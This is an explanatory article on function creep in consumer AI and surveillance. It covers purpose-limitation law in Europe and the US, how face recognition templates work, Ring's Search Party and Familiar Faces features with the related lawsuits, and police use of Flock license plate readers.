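# Function creep: how consumer AI gets repurposed for surveillance

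## What function creep is and what purpose limitation promises

Function creep is the expansion of a data system beyond the purpose for which people introduced and accepted it. It happens, for example, when a company installs a camera to deter burglars and later uses the footage to discipline staff, or when a government takes fingerprints to process asylum claims and later gives the police access to them. The term is common in surveillance studies and privacy law, where it is nearly always a criticism. Function creep matters for consumer AI because phones, doorbells and photo collections produce large numbers of records about people. It also matters because perception systems, which are software that turns images, sound or location signals into statements about people, objects or places, can extract new facts from existing records.

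The main legal answer to function creep is purpose limitation, the principle that an organization holding personal data for a stated purpose may not use the data in ways incompatible with that purpose. The principle is general in European law but piecemeal in American law.

### Koops's definition

In *The concept of function creep* (2021), the legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops observed that hundreds of publications a year mentioned function creep but none had analyzed the concept. He defined it as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable" change in the "proper activity" of a system that processes data.

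A system's "proper activity" is what the people who accepted it think it should do. Course notes on the term, AI Digital Ethics Utrecht's *function creep*, give the example of a hammer, whose function is to hit nails even though it can also crush a skull. A "transformative" change is a change in kind. A building's owner makes such a change by starting to grade employees from camera footage, but not by adding a second camera at the back door, which only does more of the same.

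"Imperceptibly" is the word most easily misread. Koops uses it to modify "transformative", so people may see the new feature and still miss that the system has turned into a different one. Often this happens because nobody explicitly decides to make that change. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) also interprets Koops as describing expansion without an explicit decision, which makes the process hard to detect or control.

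"Contestable" follows from the other two, because the change called for debate and did not get it. The change may still turn out to be good. Koops distinguishes creep from innovation by locating the concern both in the change itself and in the failure to acknowledge that it needs discussion. The looser definition in common use, a gradual widening beyond the original purpose, leaves out that failure. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, has pointed out that this definition would also cover a good deal of innovation and artistic practice.

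On this account, people who call something function creep are asking for a debate that was skipped. In keeping with this, Koops proposes that those responsible for a system regularly assess how it works. Where it has crept, they should either argue that the change fits what the system should do or take steps to make it more acceptable.

### The objection that creep is normal

Koops's definition leaves open who decides what a system's proper activity is. Arif Kornweitz starts from that gap in *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, an essay for the AI Now Institute. Kornweitz argues that engineers build face recognition and other algorithmic systems to take on new functions, and that this is one of the systems' core features. A model that classifies tents in satellite images well enough can estimate the population of a refugee camp, and whoever holds the model can find further uses for it.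 Calling each new use an aberration implies that the designers otherwise have the system under control. Kornweitz thinks this belief in control by design is what lets function creep happen.

His main case is the United Nations World Food Programme, which holds biometric data on aid recipients. When it announced a partnership with Palantir, an American data analytics firm with ties to the intelligence sector, Red Crescent workers in Syria feared that the Assad government would treat them as suppliers of data to American agencies. The Programme said Palantir had no access to the personal data. The mere possibility of a new use put the workers in danger, but neither Koops's definition nor a purpose limitation rule covers a change that has not occurred.

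Kornweitz also sees a use for function creep. Researchers led by Ziad Obermeyer examined a system that scored patients' health risks. They inferred the patients' race, which the algorithm did not include as a variable, and found that the system rated Black patients healthier than equally sick white patients because it used past spending as a stand-in for need. In Kornweitz's terms, they repurposed the system and exposed a harm that its official purpose had hidden.

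Koops's definition, however, doesn't claim that creep is rare, and a routine change can still go unacknowledged. Kornweitz is really criticizing the habit of treating creep as an accident, and he seems right about that. Tijmen Wisman had already asked in *Purpose and Function Creep by Design* (2013) whether European policy on internet-connected devices amounted to planned creep. The Syrian case is harder for Koops, though it could also be read as showing why people need limits they can believe in.

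Technology built for repurposing is not, however, bound to spread. In *Reassembling surveillance creep*, Bøge and Lauritsen describe how studies of surveillance often assume that the technology spreads by a logic of its own, and contrast this with the work of Dahl and Sætnan, who trace creep to users' creativity. If people cause the spread, they can also refuse it. Kornweitz's argument does show that a stated purpose restrains very little unless something enforces it.

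### Three routes out of a stated purpose

Function creep can happen when a new organization gets the data. For example, energy companies collect smart-meter readings for billing and running the grid, and police may want the same readings to find indoor cannabis farms.

The same user may put a technology to a new purpose. A bus company makes drivers take a breath test before each shift, then quietly uses the time stamps to check who came in late.

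A software update may also give installed sensors a new ability. In June 2026, Wired reported that Meta had sent face recognition code to millions of its smart glasses. *Move Fast, Surveil Things* (Cooper Quintin, 2026) reported that the Electronic Frontier Foundation had confirmed the code's presence by analyzing the app.

The routes to function creep differ in how much evidence they leave. A transfer to a new user usually leaves a request, a contract or a court order. A new purpose within one organization may leave no evidence until someone faces a disciplinary hearing. A software update changes what a device can do to bystanders, the people it records who neither own nor control it, but they get no notice of the update.

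Old legal permissions make function creep through software worse. In *Function creep, altered affordances, and safeguard rollbacks* (2022), published on the constitutional law site Verfassungsblog, Markus Naarttijärvi traced Swedish surveillance law from 1945 onward and found that lawmakers kept reusing the same privacy analysis of communications metadata almost word for word. They kept the same legal category even as the metadata it covered went from a list of numbers dialed from a landline in the 1960s to the minute-by-minute location of a mobile phone.

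### Purpose limitation in European law

Article 5(1)(b) of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, sets out the principle of purpose limitation. Organizations must collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and may not process them further in a way incompatible with those purposes. The wording comes from a 1995 directive, and the fullest official reading of it is still *Opinion 03/2013 on purpose limitation* (2013) by the Article 29 Working Party, then the joint advisory body of Europe's data protection regulators. The opinion divides the principle into two parts, purpose specification and compatible use, and says that it inhibits "mission creep".

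Purpose limitation first requires a specific purpose, because a vague one would permit any use. According to *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025), an overview of the law, phrases such as "product development" or "optimizing services" are too abstract to meet this requirement.

A new purpose can differ from the original one and still be compatible with it. Article 6(4) lists five factors for deciding whether it is. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *GDPR Article 6* summarizes them as the link between the old and new purposes, the context of collection, the nature of the data, the consequences for the people concerned, and the safeguards. The Working Party gives the example of a company that puts a camera over its main entrance, with a sign saying that it is there for security. The recordings show the receptionist away from her desk, smoking and chatting, while calls go unanswered.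 The five factors help determine whether her employer may use the recordings against her.

- Link: security and staff performance are unrelated purposes.
- Context: the sign led her to expect security monitoring only, and as an employee she had little choice about the camera.
- Nature of the data: the recordings are video footage of an identifiable person.
- Consequences: she could face disciplinary action.
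- Safeguards: nobody told her about any purpose beyond security.

Every factor counts against the employer, and the Working Party saw a strong indication of incompatibility. On balance, it reached the opposite result for an electricity network operator that searches meter readings for signs of tampering. Fraud prevention is connected to supplying and billing for energy, customers can reasonably expect it, and the operator in the example had consulted regulators and set up procedures for correcting errors. The Working Party warned that different facts could change either result. According to the legal guide *Change of Purpose (Article 6(4) GDPR)*, the EU's Court of Justice tightened the test somewhat in 2023 by requiring "a concrete, coherent and sufficiently close link" between the purposes.

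Purpose limitation has weaknesses. *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2025), which discusses the older directive, points to cleverly worded consent requests and to firms that might present predictive modeling as "statistics", a favored category. Under the GDPR, further processing for archiving in the public interest, research or statistics still does not count as incompatible with the original purpose, provided that extra safeguards apply. In a 2026 draft, the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, proposed treating scientific research as compatible without a further test. The member states settled their position on the wider set of GDPR amendments in October, according to the Council's *Digital rulebook* (2026). They must still negotiate with the European Parliament, as Lexie White reported in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating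 stance*, so the existing text stands for now.

For surveillance, the exception that counts most is in the opening words of Article 6(4). As the text reproduced by The DPO Centre shows, the five-factor test applies only where the new use rests neither on the person's consent nor on a law that is "a necessary and proportionate measure in a democratic society" to protect certain public objectives. Article 23(1) lists those objectives, and they include national security and the prevention and prosecution of crime. A legislature can therefore authorize a use that plainly fails the compatibility test. (Police forces' own processing comes under a separate directive, which has its own purpose rule.)

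In one example, the Working Party judged that keeping everyone's telephone records for a year for investigators to use was clearly incompatible with the purpose of providing a phone service, so only a necessary and proportionate law could justify it. The Court of Justice struck down the EU directive behind that practice in 2014. The Working Party said much the same about letting police search Eurodac, the database of asylum seekers' fingerprints, adding that the mere existence of data is no reason to use them for something else. EU lawmakers approved police access within months. Purpose limitation therefore has some force against companies, but a state can write its own exception, and protection then depends almost entirely on whether a court later finds that exception disproportionate.

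### The United States

The United States has no general federal equivalent. The closest is the Privacy Act of 1974, which forbids federal agencies to disclose a person's record without consent, with some exceptions. One exception is for "routine use", which the Act defines as a use compatible with the purpose for which the agency collected the record. European law also uses the word "compatible", but under the Privacy Act the agency decides for itself what is compatible and publishes a notice in the Federal Register. Agencies have often drafted these notices broadly. A separate exception covers requests from law enforcement. The Act does not cover state and local police or regulate what companies do with their own customers' data.

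The U.S. Constitution only partly fills this gap. The Fourth Amendment protects people against unreasonable searches, but under the third-party doctrine a person generally has no reasonable expectation of privacy in information they voluntarily give to someone else. The Supreme Court applied this doctrine to bank records in *United States v. Miller* (1976) and to dialed telephone numbers in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979). Giving data to a company for one purpose therefore mostly ends the customer's constitutional claim against the government, whereas in Europe it limits what the company may do with the data. U.S. statutes still require a warrant or court order for some kinds of record. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court made an exception to the doctrine and required a warrant to get a week or more of a phone's location history from the network operator. It later took up Google's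 location data in *Chatrie v. United States*.

Companies are held mainly to the promises in their own privacy policies. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue a firm that breaks its policy for deceiving its customers. Some states go further. California, for example, requires businesses to keep their use of personal information proportionate to the purpose for which they collected it, or to another disclosed purpose that fits the context in which they collected it.

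Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, the strictest American rule for face data, in effect requires purpose specification. Before a private company collects a fingerprint, a voiceprint or a scan of face geometry, it must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, for what purpose and for how long, and obtain a written release. The company may not sell the data, and must destroy them once the original purpose is satisfied or within three years of the person's last contact with the company, whichever comes first.

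The Illinois law gets its force from the private right to sue. A person can claim $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, and the state's supreme court held in 2019 that the claimant need not show any further injury. Facebook paid $650 million to settle a case over the face templates behind its photo-tagging suggestions. In 2024, lawmakers reduced potential liability by limiting each person to one recovery for repeated collection by the same method. Function creep tends to lead to government use, but the law exempts state and local government agencies, and contractors while they work for those agencies.

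### How a face becomes a template

A scan of face geometry, as Illinois calls it, is roughly a face template, which is a list of numbers computed from a face image. *Secure Method for Biometric-Based Recognition with Integrated Cryptographic Functions*, a paper on biometric security, describes the usual stages of a biometric system, from data collection through feature extraction to matching.

1. Software finds the face in a photo or video frame, then crops and straightens it so that the eyes and mouth sit in standard positions.
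2. A neural network converts the cropped image into a few hundred numbers. Its developers have trained it on many photos of many people, so that two pictures of one person give similar lists and pictures of different people give dissimilar ones.
3. The system stores the list, usually with a name or a link to the source photo. A set of stored templates is a gallery.
4. When a new face arrives, the software computes its template and measures the distance to a stored one, for instance by adding up the squared differences between corresponding numbers.
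5. If the distance falls below a threshold chosen by the operator, the software reports a possible match.

A phone that unlocks for its owner compares the scanned face only with the owner's template. *Biometric Identification Based on Keystroke Dynamics* calls this verification, because the user first declares an identity and the system checks it. In identification, the user declares no identity, so the software compares the face with every template in the gallery. The person need not cooperate with this one-to-many search or even know about it.

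The number of false matches also grows with the size of the gallery. Suppose the software wrongly matches two strangers once in a million comparisons. That error rate is negligible for a phone with one owner, but a search of a gallery of ten million strangers would return ten wrong people on average. A stricter threshold would reduce that number but miss more true matches.

Very little in this procedure depends on why someone took the photo. Holiday pictures can go through the same steps as police mugshots, and a photo archive becomes a gallery as soon as somebody runs the software over it. Deleting the templates does not undo this if the photos remain, because a newer network can compute new templates from them. People also cannot change their faces after a leak as they would a password, and *Fuzzy Vaults in Biometric Cryptosystems*, a survey of template protection, describes the loss from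 a compromised template as irreversible. Searching millions of templates from one terminal also removes the protection that clumsy paper records once gave people by accident, which *A Failure to "Do No Harm"*, a study of India's Aadhaar identity program, calls "privacy by obscurity".

### Law, backlash and cancelled contracts

Three restraints have kept systems like these to their original purpose or pulled them back toward it. The first is law of the European or Illinois kind, and the EU's AI Act also restricts certain uses of face recognition.

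Public backlash can limit surveillance faster than a court can, but the limits may not last. Naarttijärvi describes an example from Sweden. In 2008 the country let its signals intelligence agency collect traffic from fiber-optic cables crossing the border, and fierce opposition forced the government to bar the police and the security service from directing that collection. In 2013 both gained the power to direct it, with the safeguard that they could not receive intelligence on matters under criminal investigation. In 2019 Sweden replaced that rule with a ban only on using the material in such investigations. Naarttijärvi calls this kind of change a safeguard rollback and notes that its technical legal details attract little public interest.

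The third restraint is cancelling a contract. A city can stop paying for a camera network, or a supplier can refuse a customer whose plans break its usage policy, which lists prohibited uses of the product. Neither has to wait for a legislature or prove a violation in court. But a cancellation binds only the two parties, and the customer may be free to buy something similar elsewhere.

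## Ring doorbells and AI search across a neighborhood

Ring makes video doorbells and home security cameras. A Ring doorbell detects and films movement near the door and alerts the owner's phone. Paying subscribers can save the recordings on Ring's servers. Jamie Siminoff founded the company in 2013 to let people see and answer callers from anywhere, and Amazon bought it in 2018. Ring has since connected its customers' cameras to a neighborhood message board, to police departments and to AI software that searches many households' recordings at once.

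Whether this is function creep depends partly on whose view of Ring's purpose counts. Most buyers presumably want to know who is at the door or who took a parcel. Amazon describes Ring's mission as making neighborhoods safer, so it can argue that helping the police was always part of the product. Nobody asked bystanders to agree to either purpose.

### Footage requests from the police

In 2018 Ring launched Neighbors, a free app where residents post videos and warnings about nearby crime. It then partnered with police departments and gave them their own access to the app. Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts began questioning Amazon about these partnerships in 2019. Ring had more than 400 police partners at the time, according to Senator Markey's office (2026). The number passed 2,000 within a few years.

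An officer who wanted footage chose an area on a map and a time range, and Ring emailed the camera owners in that area. Owners could send clips or ignore the message, and the police did not learn who had ignored it. In 2021 Ring replaced the private emails with public posts in its Neighbors app, so anyone using the app could see what the police were asking for.

Police do not need a warrant when an owner voluntarily hands over a clip, and the people in the clip have no say. Police could also get recordings without the owner's agreement, with a warrant or by telling Ring that someone was in immediate danger. Amazon told Senator Ed Markey in July 2022 that it had released footage under this emergency exception 11 times so far that year.

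In January 2024 Ring closed the request tool. Warrants and emergency requests continued as before. Siminoff, who had left in 2023, returned to run Ring in 2025. That year the company brought back police requests under the name Community Requests, working with Axon, which makes body cameras and the software many police departments use to store evidence. As GeekWire describes it, local police ask nearby Ring users for footage during an active investigation and users choose whether to share it, much as with the old tool. Siminoff has said that Community Requests helped investigators after a shooting near Brown University in December 2025.

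The pause therefore lasted less than two years. Ring had imposed it voluntarily, and no law or contract stopped new management from ending it.

### The Federal Trade Commission's case

Meanwhile, Ring's staff had used customers' recordings for purposes few customers knew about. In May 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged in a complaint that Ring had, in its early years, let every employee and hundreds of contractors in Ukraine watch any customer's videos, whether or not their work required it. One employee spent months in 2017 looking through thousands of recordings of at least 81 women, many from cameras in bedrooms and bathrooms. The FTC also alleged that weak security had let hackers into the accounts of about 55,000 American customers. Some hackers used the cameras' speakers to threaten or insult people in their homes.

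The FTC's complaint also covered Ring's use of customers' videos to train image recognition algorithms without asking for their consent. Ring had relied on general language in its terms about improving and developing its products. European regulators would probably reject such language as too vague, but the FTC had to argue that Ring had deceived its customers by not telling them plainly about this use.

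Ring denied breaking the law but settled. It paid $5.8 million for refunds and had to set up a privacy program that restricts which staff may watch customers' videos. It also had to delete videos and face templates it had obtained before 2018, and any work products derived from those videos. The payment is small for a company owned by Amazon. Deleting the products of misused data is a stronger remedy because it stops the company from keeping what it gained from the misuse. But the order dealt with old data and left Ring free to build face recognition later, provided it told customers what it was doing.

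### How Search Party works

In the fall of 2025 Ring introduced Search Party, which uses AI to look for lost dogs in the recordings of many households. The descriptions published by Ring and Amazon give these steps:

1. A dog's owner posts a photo and description of the missing dog through the Ring app. Anyone in the United States can do this free of charge, with or without a Ring camera.
2. Outdoor Ring cameras near the owner's home start looking for the dog in their saved videos. A camera can take part only if its owner has a subscription that saves video.
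3. Software compares the dogs in those videos with the missing one. If it finds a likely match, the camera's owner gets an alert with the photo and the relevant footage.
4. The camera's owner shares the clip, phones the dog's owner or ignores the alert. A shared clip appears as a comment on the lost-dog post.
5. The search ends after a few hours unless the dog's owner renews it.

Ring tells customers that they control their footage, and no clip leaves an account until its owner agrees. But Search Party is on by default, so the software searches owners' recordings without their agreement unless they have turned it off. Consumer Reports has warned Ring owners that they might not realize some of the sharing features are on by default.

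Search Party also needed no new hardware. The Tom's Guide article *Ring's new Search Party feature can help you find your lost dog* lists every Ring doorbell model as compatible, including those people bought years earlier to watch a single door.

The feature does reunite dogs with their owners, more than once a day since the launch by Amazon's count. One owner in Wichita got their dog back within 15 minutes of seeing a neighbor's video. That is few reunions compared with the more than one million lost and found pet reports that people made in the app in a year, though those reports cover all pets. Ring has also built in some protection against misuse, since a search can cover only the area around the pet owner's home and everyone nearby can see the post that started it.

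### Familiar Faces

Ring's other new AI feature, Familiar Faces, does recognize people. Ring's *Introducing Familiar Faces* (2025) announced its American release on December 9, 2025. Unlike Search Party, it is off by default. Owners who turn it on get alerts such as "Mom at Front Door" instead of "A person is at your door".

To recognize familiar visitors, the software has to examine other callers too. Ring's help page *Familiar Faces* explains that when a person comes close enough and their face is clearly visible, the camera adds them to the owner's library as a "New Face", which the owner can then name. The library holds up to 50 profiles, and each new caller triggers a one-to-many search of it. Owners can also filter their saved videos by person, which gives them a list of every recorded visit by, say, a daughter's boyfriend.

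Ring deletes a New Face after 30 days if the camera doesn't recognize that person again, and deletes the whole library after 180 days without any recognition. A weekly courier's profile would never reach the 30-day limit. If the owner deletes it, the camera creates another on the courier's next visit.

A bystander who wants their data deleted has to ask the owner of each camera. When Markey published Amazon's answers to his questions in December 2025, his office pointed out that a delivery driver might have to make separate requests at hundreds or thousands of homes. SmarterArticles' *Your Face on File* (2026) recounts this exchange and quotes Amazon's statement that its drivers typically have at least 150 stops a day.

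Ring gives the recognition range as 9 to 13 feet for its sharper cameras and about 6 feet for ordinary high-definition ones. Recognition works less well on people who walk across the camera's view than on those who walk toward it. A camera probably won't recognize a passerby on the far side of a front lawn, but it may recognize someone walking past a row house whose door opens onto the sidewalk.

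Ring launched Familiar Faces only on its sharper cameras and has since extended it to several older models.

### What a search for people would need

Ring says that Search Party does not use AI to identify people. Several parts of it would have to change before it could.

The search would have to start from a picture or description of a person and use software that recognizes people instead of dogs. Ring already has face recognition that works at close range. Software can use other features to recognize people farther away. Baird Holm's *Doorbell Cameras in Court* (2026) notes that the equivalent feature on Google's Nest cameras also uses body size and clothing color to help identify people whose faces are hidden.

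Ring would also have to compare people across accounts. Each Familiar Faces library belongs to one customer, and Ring promises not to share the face data with anyone else. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, asked Ring whether it could identify every camera that had detected a person's face if the police compelled it to, and whether it had discussed this with the police. Ring (2025) answered "No" to both questions.

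That answer describes the system in November 2025. In the same document, Ring confirmed that it processes faces in the cloud, and according to its help page, it also stores the profiles there. If the company holds the face templates centrally, searching across accounts would probably require new software and a new policy, but no new cameras. On-device processing would make such a search much harder, as would end-to-end encryption, which makes recordings unreadable to the company. Ring offers this encryption, but customers who choose it cannot use Familiar Faces.

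Finally, Ring would have to change who can start a search and where. Pet owners can search only around their homes, but the police would want to choose the location. The police can already use Community Requests to contact camera owners near an incident, though it doesn't search the footage automatically.

Every part of Search Party except the dog recognizer would work for people without alteration. It already has the installed cameras, the saved video, the default setting that enrolls the cameras, the alert and the button for sharing a clip. Ring has persuaded or nudged millions of households into a common search system, which is arguably harder than replacing the dog recognizer. In February 2026, the EFF warned that Ring might eventually combine face recognition with neighborhood searches.

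### The Super Bowl advertisement and the Flock cancellation

Search Party attracted only modest attention until February 8, 2026, when Ring promoted it in a 30-second Super Bowl advertisement that showed cameras throughout a neighborhood tracking down a lost dog. According to Fortune's *Amazon's Ring decides maybe partnering with a police surveillance firm* (2026), viewers called the advertisement sinister, asked whether Ring would use the system to track people, and said they would turn it off. In Koops's terms, the change had been hard to perceive while it was a default setting in an app, and advertising it nationally started the debate that Ring had skipped in October.

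Four days later Ring cancelled an unrelated partnership with Flock Safety, which runs a large network of license plate readers for police departments. Ring had announced the partnership in October 2025. According to GeekWire, departments using Flock's software could have posted footage requests in Ring's Neighbors app, and owners could have answered or ignored them. The American Civil Liberties Union and other groups feared that federal agencies would eventually get the footage.

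Ring and Flock called the cancellation a joint decision. Ring said the integration would take far more time and money than expected, and did not mention the advertisement. The integration had never launched, so no customer's video had gone to Flock. It had no technical connection with Search Party, although news coverage of the advertisement often mentioned the two together. The timing makes it hard to believe the backlash played no part, but neither company has said it did.

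Within days, a leaked internal email gave critics better evidence of how Ring might expand Search Party. 404 Media's *Leaked Email Suggests Ring Plans to Expand 'Search Party' Surveillance Beyond Dogs* reported that Siminoff had written to all Ring employees in early October 2025, soon after the launch. He told them that Ring had built the foundation of Search Party "first for finding dogs" and that it would become one of the most important technologies for achieving the company's mission. He wrote that he could now see a future in which Ring would "zero out crime in neighborhoods".

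In TechRadar's *Ring says its leaked plan to 'zero out crime in neighborhoods'*, a company spokesperson replied that Siminoff had been speaking broadly about long-term potential, that no single feature was meant to eliminate crime, and that Search Party "does not process human biometrics or track people".

The email and the reply can both be accurate, since the reply describes the current product and the email describes a hope for later ones. Siminoff did not write that Ring would search for people, and crime prevention could mean something less than that. When he defended the feature on television that week, the only extension he announced was to cats. But searching for animals would do little to prevent crime, and the reply does not commit to keeping the system to animals.

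The backlash ended the option for police to request footage through Flock's software before anyone had used it, but police could still ask Ring owners for footage through Community Requests. Search Party stayed on by default. Ring also kept Familiar Faces, which Markey had asked Amazon to withdraw, and launched it in the United Kingdom in April 2026.

Some customers returned their cameras. The anger may also have made it harder for Ring to introduce a search for people, though nobody outside the company can measure that. Ring canceled a contract, which was the quickest concession it could make because it removed nothing that customers were already using.

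### The doorbell lawsuits

By the summer of 2026, the argument over Familiar Faces had moved to the courts. Ring does not offer the feature in Illinois, Texas, Quebec or Portland, Oregon, and cites specific legislation as the reason on its help page. Google disables Nest's version, Familiar Face Detection, in Illinois. The doorbells still work in those places, so both companies can sell them without face recognition when the legal risk is high enough.

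The people now suing live elsewhere. In *Sigwalt v. Amazon.com, Inc.* (2026), filed in federal court in Seattle on June 1, Charles Sigwalt of Virginia alleges that Ring cameras collected his face template without his consent when he visited friends and relatives. He wants to represent millions of people who have passed a Ring camera with Familiar Faces turned on. He also alleges that Ring keeps face data longer than it admits, because a customer who cancels a subscription and later renews it can use the old profiles again. This allegation looks weak because, according to Ring's current help page, the 180-day deletion rule applies with or without a subscription.

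Eight other Virginia residents sued Google on June 29 in *Fennessy v. Google*. Barbara Trevino, a Californian who walks past Nest cameras in her neighborhood, filed *Trevino v. Google* on July 1. Levine (2026) reports in *Google Nest Facial Recognition Lawsuits Over Familiar Faces* that a judge in California combined them on September 4 with a later case, *Miller v. Google*, as *In re Nest Privacy Litigation*. Baird Holm mentions another suit by Virginia residents, *Morgan v. Google*.

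CNET covered *Sigwalt*, *Fennessy* and *Trevino* together in a report on October 14, 2026, a day after Apple announced home cameras and a doorbell that can recognize familiar faces. According to SmarterArticles, the companies responded that they protect the data and that it stays on the device. The second claim is wrong for Ring, which has itself said, on its help page and in its answers to the EFF, that the face data is in the cloud.

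Consent is the central issue in these cases. The camera's owner turns the feature on, but the software measures other people's faces. Both companies tell owners that local law may require them to get visitors' consent. An owner can ask a babysitter but has no practical way to ask a courier before the camera films her. The EFF asked Ring whether it would seek consent from anyone other than camera owners. Ring replied that it expects customers to obey the law and shows them a reminder in the app.

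In September, Amazon and Ring asked the court to dismiss Sigwalt's case. They argue that the plaintiffs have not shown that Ring processed the plaintiffs' faces, according to *Amazon and Ring seek dismissal of Familiar Faces biometric privacy lawsuit* (Kimery, 2026). This is a serious obstacle, because people can sue in federal court only if they can show that they were injured themselves, and visitors cannot tell from a doorbell whether face recognition is on. The Fennessy plaintiffs anticipated this argument by alleging that Google had built its system so that they could not find out whether it had processed their faces. If the courts side with the companies, bystanders will be unable to sue over the scanning because they cannot see it happening.

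Amazon and Ring also argue that plaintiffs cannot use broader state laws to create biometric claims that lawmakers never authorized. Sigwalt relies on claims such as unjust enrichment and intrusion upon seclusion, which is the tort of prying into what a person reasonably expects to keep private. Courts have seldom found such an expectation in places where anyone can look. The plaintiffs' best answer is probably that a visitor to a porch expects to be seen, and perhaps filmed, but does not expect a company to compute a template that can identify her on every later visit. Illinois legislators accepted that distinction in 2008. The main legal question in these cases is whether judges elsewhere can adopt it without a statute.

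No court has yet found either company liable or approved a class. The plaintiffs in the combined Google case were due to file a new complaint by October 19, and Google's response was due on December 1, 2026.

### Cameras that film beyond the home in European law

European law puts duties on the camera's owner that most American states do not. The GDPR exempts "purely personal or household activity", so nobody needs a legal basis to keep an address book or a family photo album. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Ryneš* (2014), under the directive that preceded the GDPR, that this exemption does not cover a home security camera that also films public space.

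František Ryneš, a Czech homeowner, put a camera under his roof after strangers repeatedly broke his windows. It filmed his entrance, the public footpath and the door of the house opposite. After another attack in 2007, he gave the recording to the police, who identified two suspects. One of them questioned whether the recording was legal, and the Czech data protection office found that Ryneš had broken the law by filming people on the street without their consent or proper notice. He argued that protecting his family was a household matter. The EU's Court of Justice disagreed because the camera pointed outward from his property, even if only in part.

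The Court added that protecting one's property, health and life can be a legitimate interest that justifies filming without consent. But an owner who films the street has much the same data protection duties as a shop, including having a specified purpose, telling people about the camera and recording no more than the purpose requires.

An English judge applied these duties to Ring equipment in *Fairhurst v Woodard* (2021). Jon Woodard had installed a Ring doorbell and several other cameras after thieves tried to steal his car. His neighbor Mary Fairhurst objected that they covered her property and could pick up her conversations. The judge found that Woodard had harassed her, partly by misleading her about the cameras, and had broken data protection law.

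The doorbell filmed Fairhurst only incidentally as she walked by, and the judge thought Woodard's interest in protecting his home outweighed this intrusion. But the devices could also pick up speech from well beyond the area they filmed, and the judge held that preventing crime did not require this. In effect, she used the stated purpose to decide which of the product's functions its owner could lawfully use. The decision came from a county court, so it does not bind other judges.

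Neither case involved face recognition, for which the rules are stricter. Under the GDPR and its British version, using face templates to identify people generally requires their explicit consent or one of a few narrow exceptions. After *Ryneš*, a British owner who turns on Familiar Faces at a door facing the sidewalk would seem to need the consent of every passerby whose face the doorbell measures. The household exemption may still cover an owner whose camera sees only a private porch, but it does not cover the company, because under the GDPR's preamble the law applies to firms that supply the means for household processing. Amazon's *Introducing Familiar Faces* describes the feature to British customers as opt-in, meaning that the doorbell's owner chooses to turn it on.

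## Flock license plate readers and the cities that cancelled

Flock Safety, whose partnership with Ring ended in February 2026, sells license plate readers. These cameras photograph passing vehicles and store the plate, time and place in a searchable database. Most of Flock's customers are police departments and other public bodies, but businesses and homeowner associations buy the cameras too. The company started in Atlanta in 2017, and its early customers were neighborhoods that wanted to catch burglars and car thieves. Its customers have since pooled their records in a network that covers 49 states, and police have searched it for immigrants, protesters and their own former partners.

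Hundreds of local governments have cancelled their Flock contracts since the start of 2025, so Flock is the best-documented case of what cancelling a surveillance contract achieves.

### How the cameras and the shared database work

A Flock camera usually stands on a pole beside the road and photographs each vehicle from behind. Software reads the plate and notes other features, such as make, color, a roof rack or a bumper sticker, so an officer can search for a car without knowing its plate. The record goes to Flock's cloud database. According to Jax Today's *Flock announces changes amid backlash over surveillance cameras* (2026), the cameras record every passing vehicle, so nearly all the records concern people who are not suspected of anything.

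Flock's software compares each new plate with lists of stolen cars and wanted people, and alerts police when one matches. Officers can also search by plate or vehicle description to find when and where cameras recorded a vehicle. Unlike alerts, these searches require the system to keep records of all the vehicles that pass its cameras.

A department can let particular agencies search its cameras, or it can join a wider pool. To search other members' cameras through Flock's national pool, National Lookup, a department has to share its own. Businesses and homeowner associations can also give local police access to their cameras. Officers enter a reason for each search, and Flock keeps a log. Through National Lookup, a detective in one state can search cameras that a town council in another state bought to deal with local car theft, and the council probably won't find out unless somebody reads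 the log.

Flock has also added new kinds of search. TechSpot's *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace* (2026) quotes Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights group, who said that customers can now search by keyword and for people. An officer can search for "white pickup with a ladder in the back," for example. Searching for people extends the system to those on foot, who have no license plate. Laperruque also said that the Border Patrol uses AI to find driving patterns in plate records and stops drivers whose patterns look suspicious. A council that approved a tool for finding stolen cars probably did not have these uses in mind.

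### From car theft to immigration enforcement

Search logs provided the first good evidence of how far the use of the cameras had spread. In May 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that local and state police had run more than 4,000 searches that were for federal agencies or appeared to concern immigration. U.S. Immigration and Customs Enforcement had no contract with Flock, but officers with access ran the searches for it, sometimes as an informal favor. The agency therefore got the information without any city agreeing to supply it.

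Some federal agencies had direct access too. An August 2025 audit by the Illinois secretary of state found that Flock had broken state law by letting U.S. Customs and Border Protection search Illinois plate data through National Lookup (City of Berkeley, 2026). Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, responded to reports about federal access that month with a company statement, *Ensuring Local Compliance* (Langley, 2025). He acknowledged "limited pilots" with Customs and Border Protection and Homeland Security Investigations, and conceded that some of Flock's public statements had been inaccurate.

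Cities often did not know who was searching their license plate data. Researchers at the University of Washington examined records from 31 police agencies in their state and found that at least eight had set up direct sharing with the Border Patrol, which had also searched the data of at least ten more that had never authorized it. *Cities Are Rethinking Flock Cameras* (Lee, 2026) reports that Mountain View, California, voted unanimously in February 2026 to leave Flock over unauthorized access. Cleveland learned that immigration authorities had used its cameras without its knowledge, but in July it still extended its contract for six months while it looked for another supplier. *Cleveland extends Flock contract 6 months, promises guardrails* (Richmond, 2026) reports that six council members opposed the extension.

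Illinois and California already had laws against some of this sharing. In October 2025, California's attorney general sued the city of El Cajon, alleging that it had systematically and illegally shared plate data with federal agencies. A state law that limits sharing is a stronger protection than a city's stated purpose, but someone still has to discover violations, which here took auditors, reporters and a lawsuit.

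The Electronic Frontier Foundation analyzed 12 million logged searches and found that more than 50 agencies had run searches connected with protests, some giving only the word "protest" as the reason.

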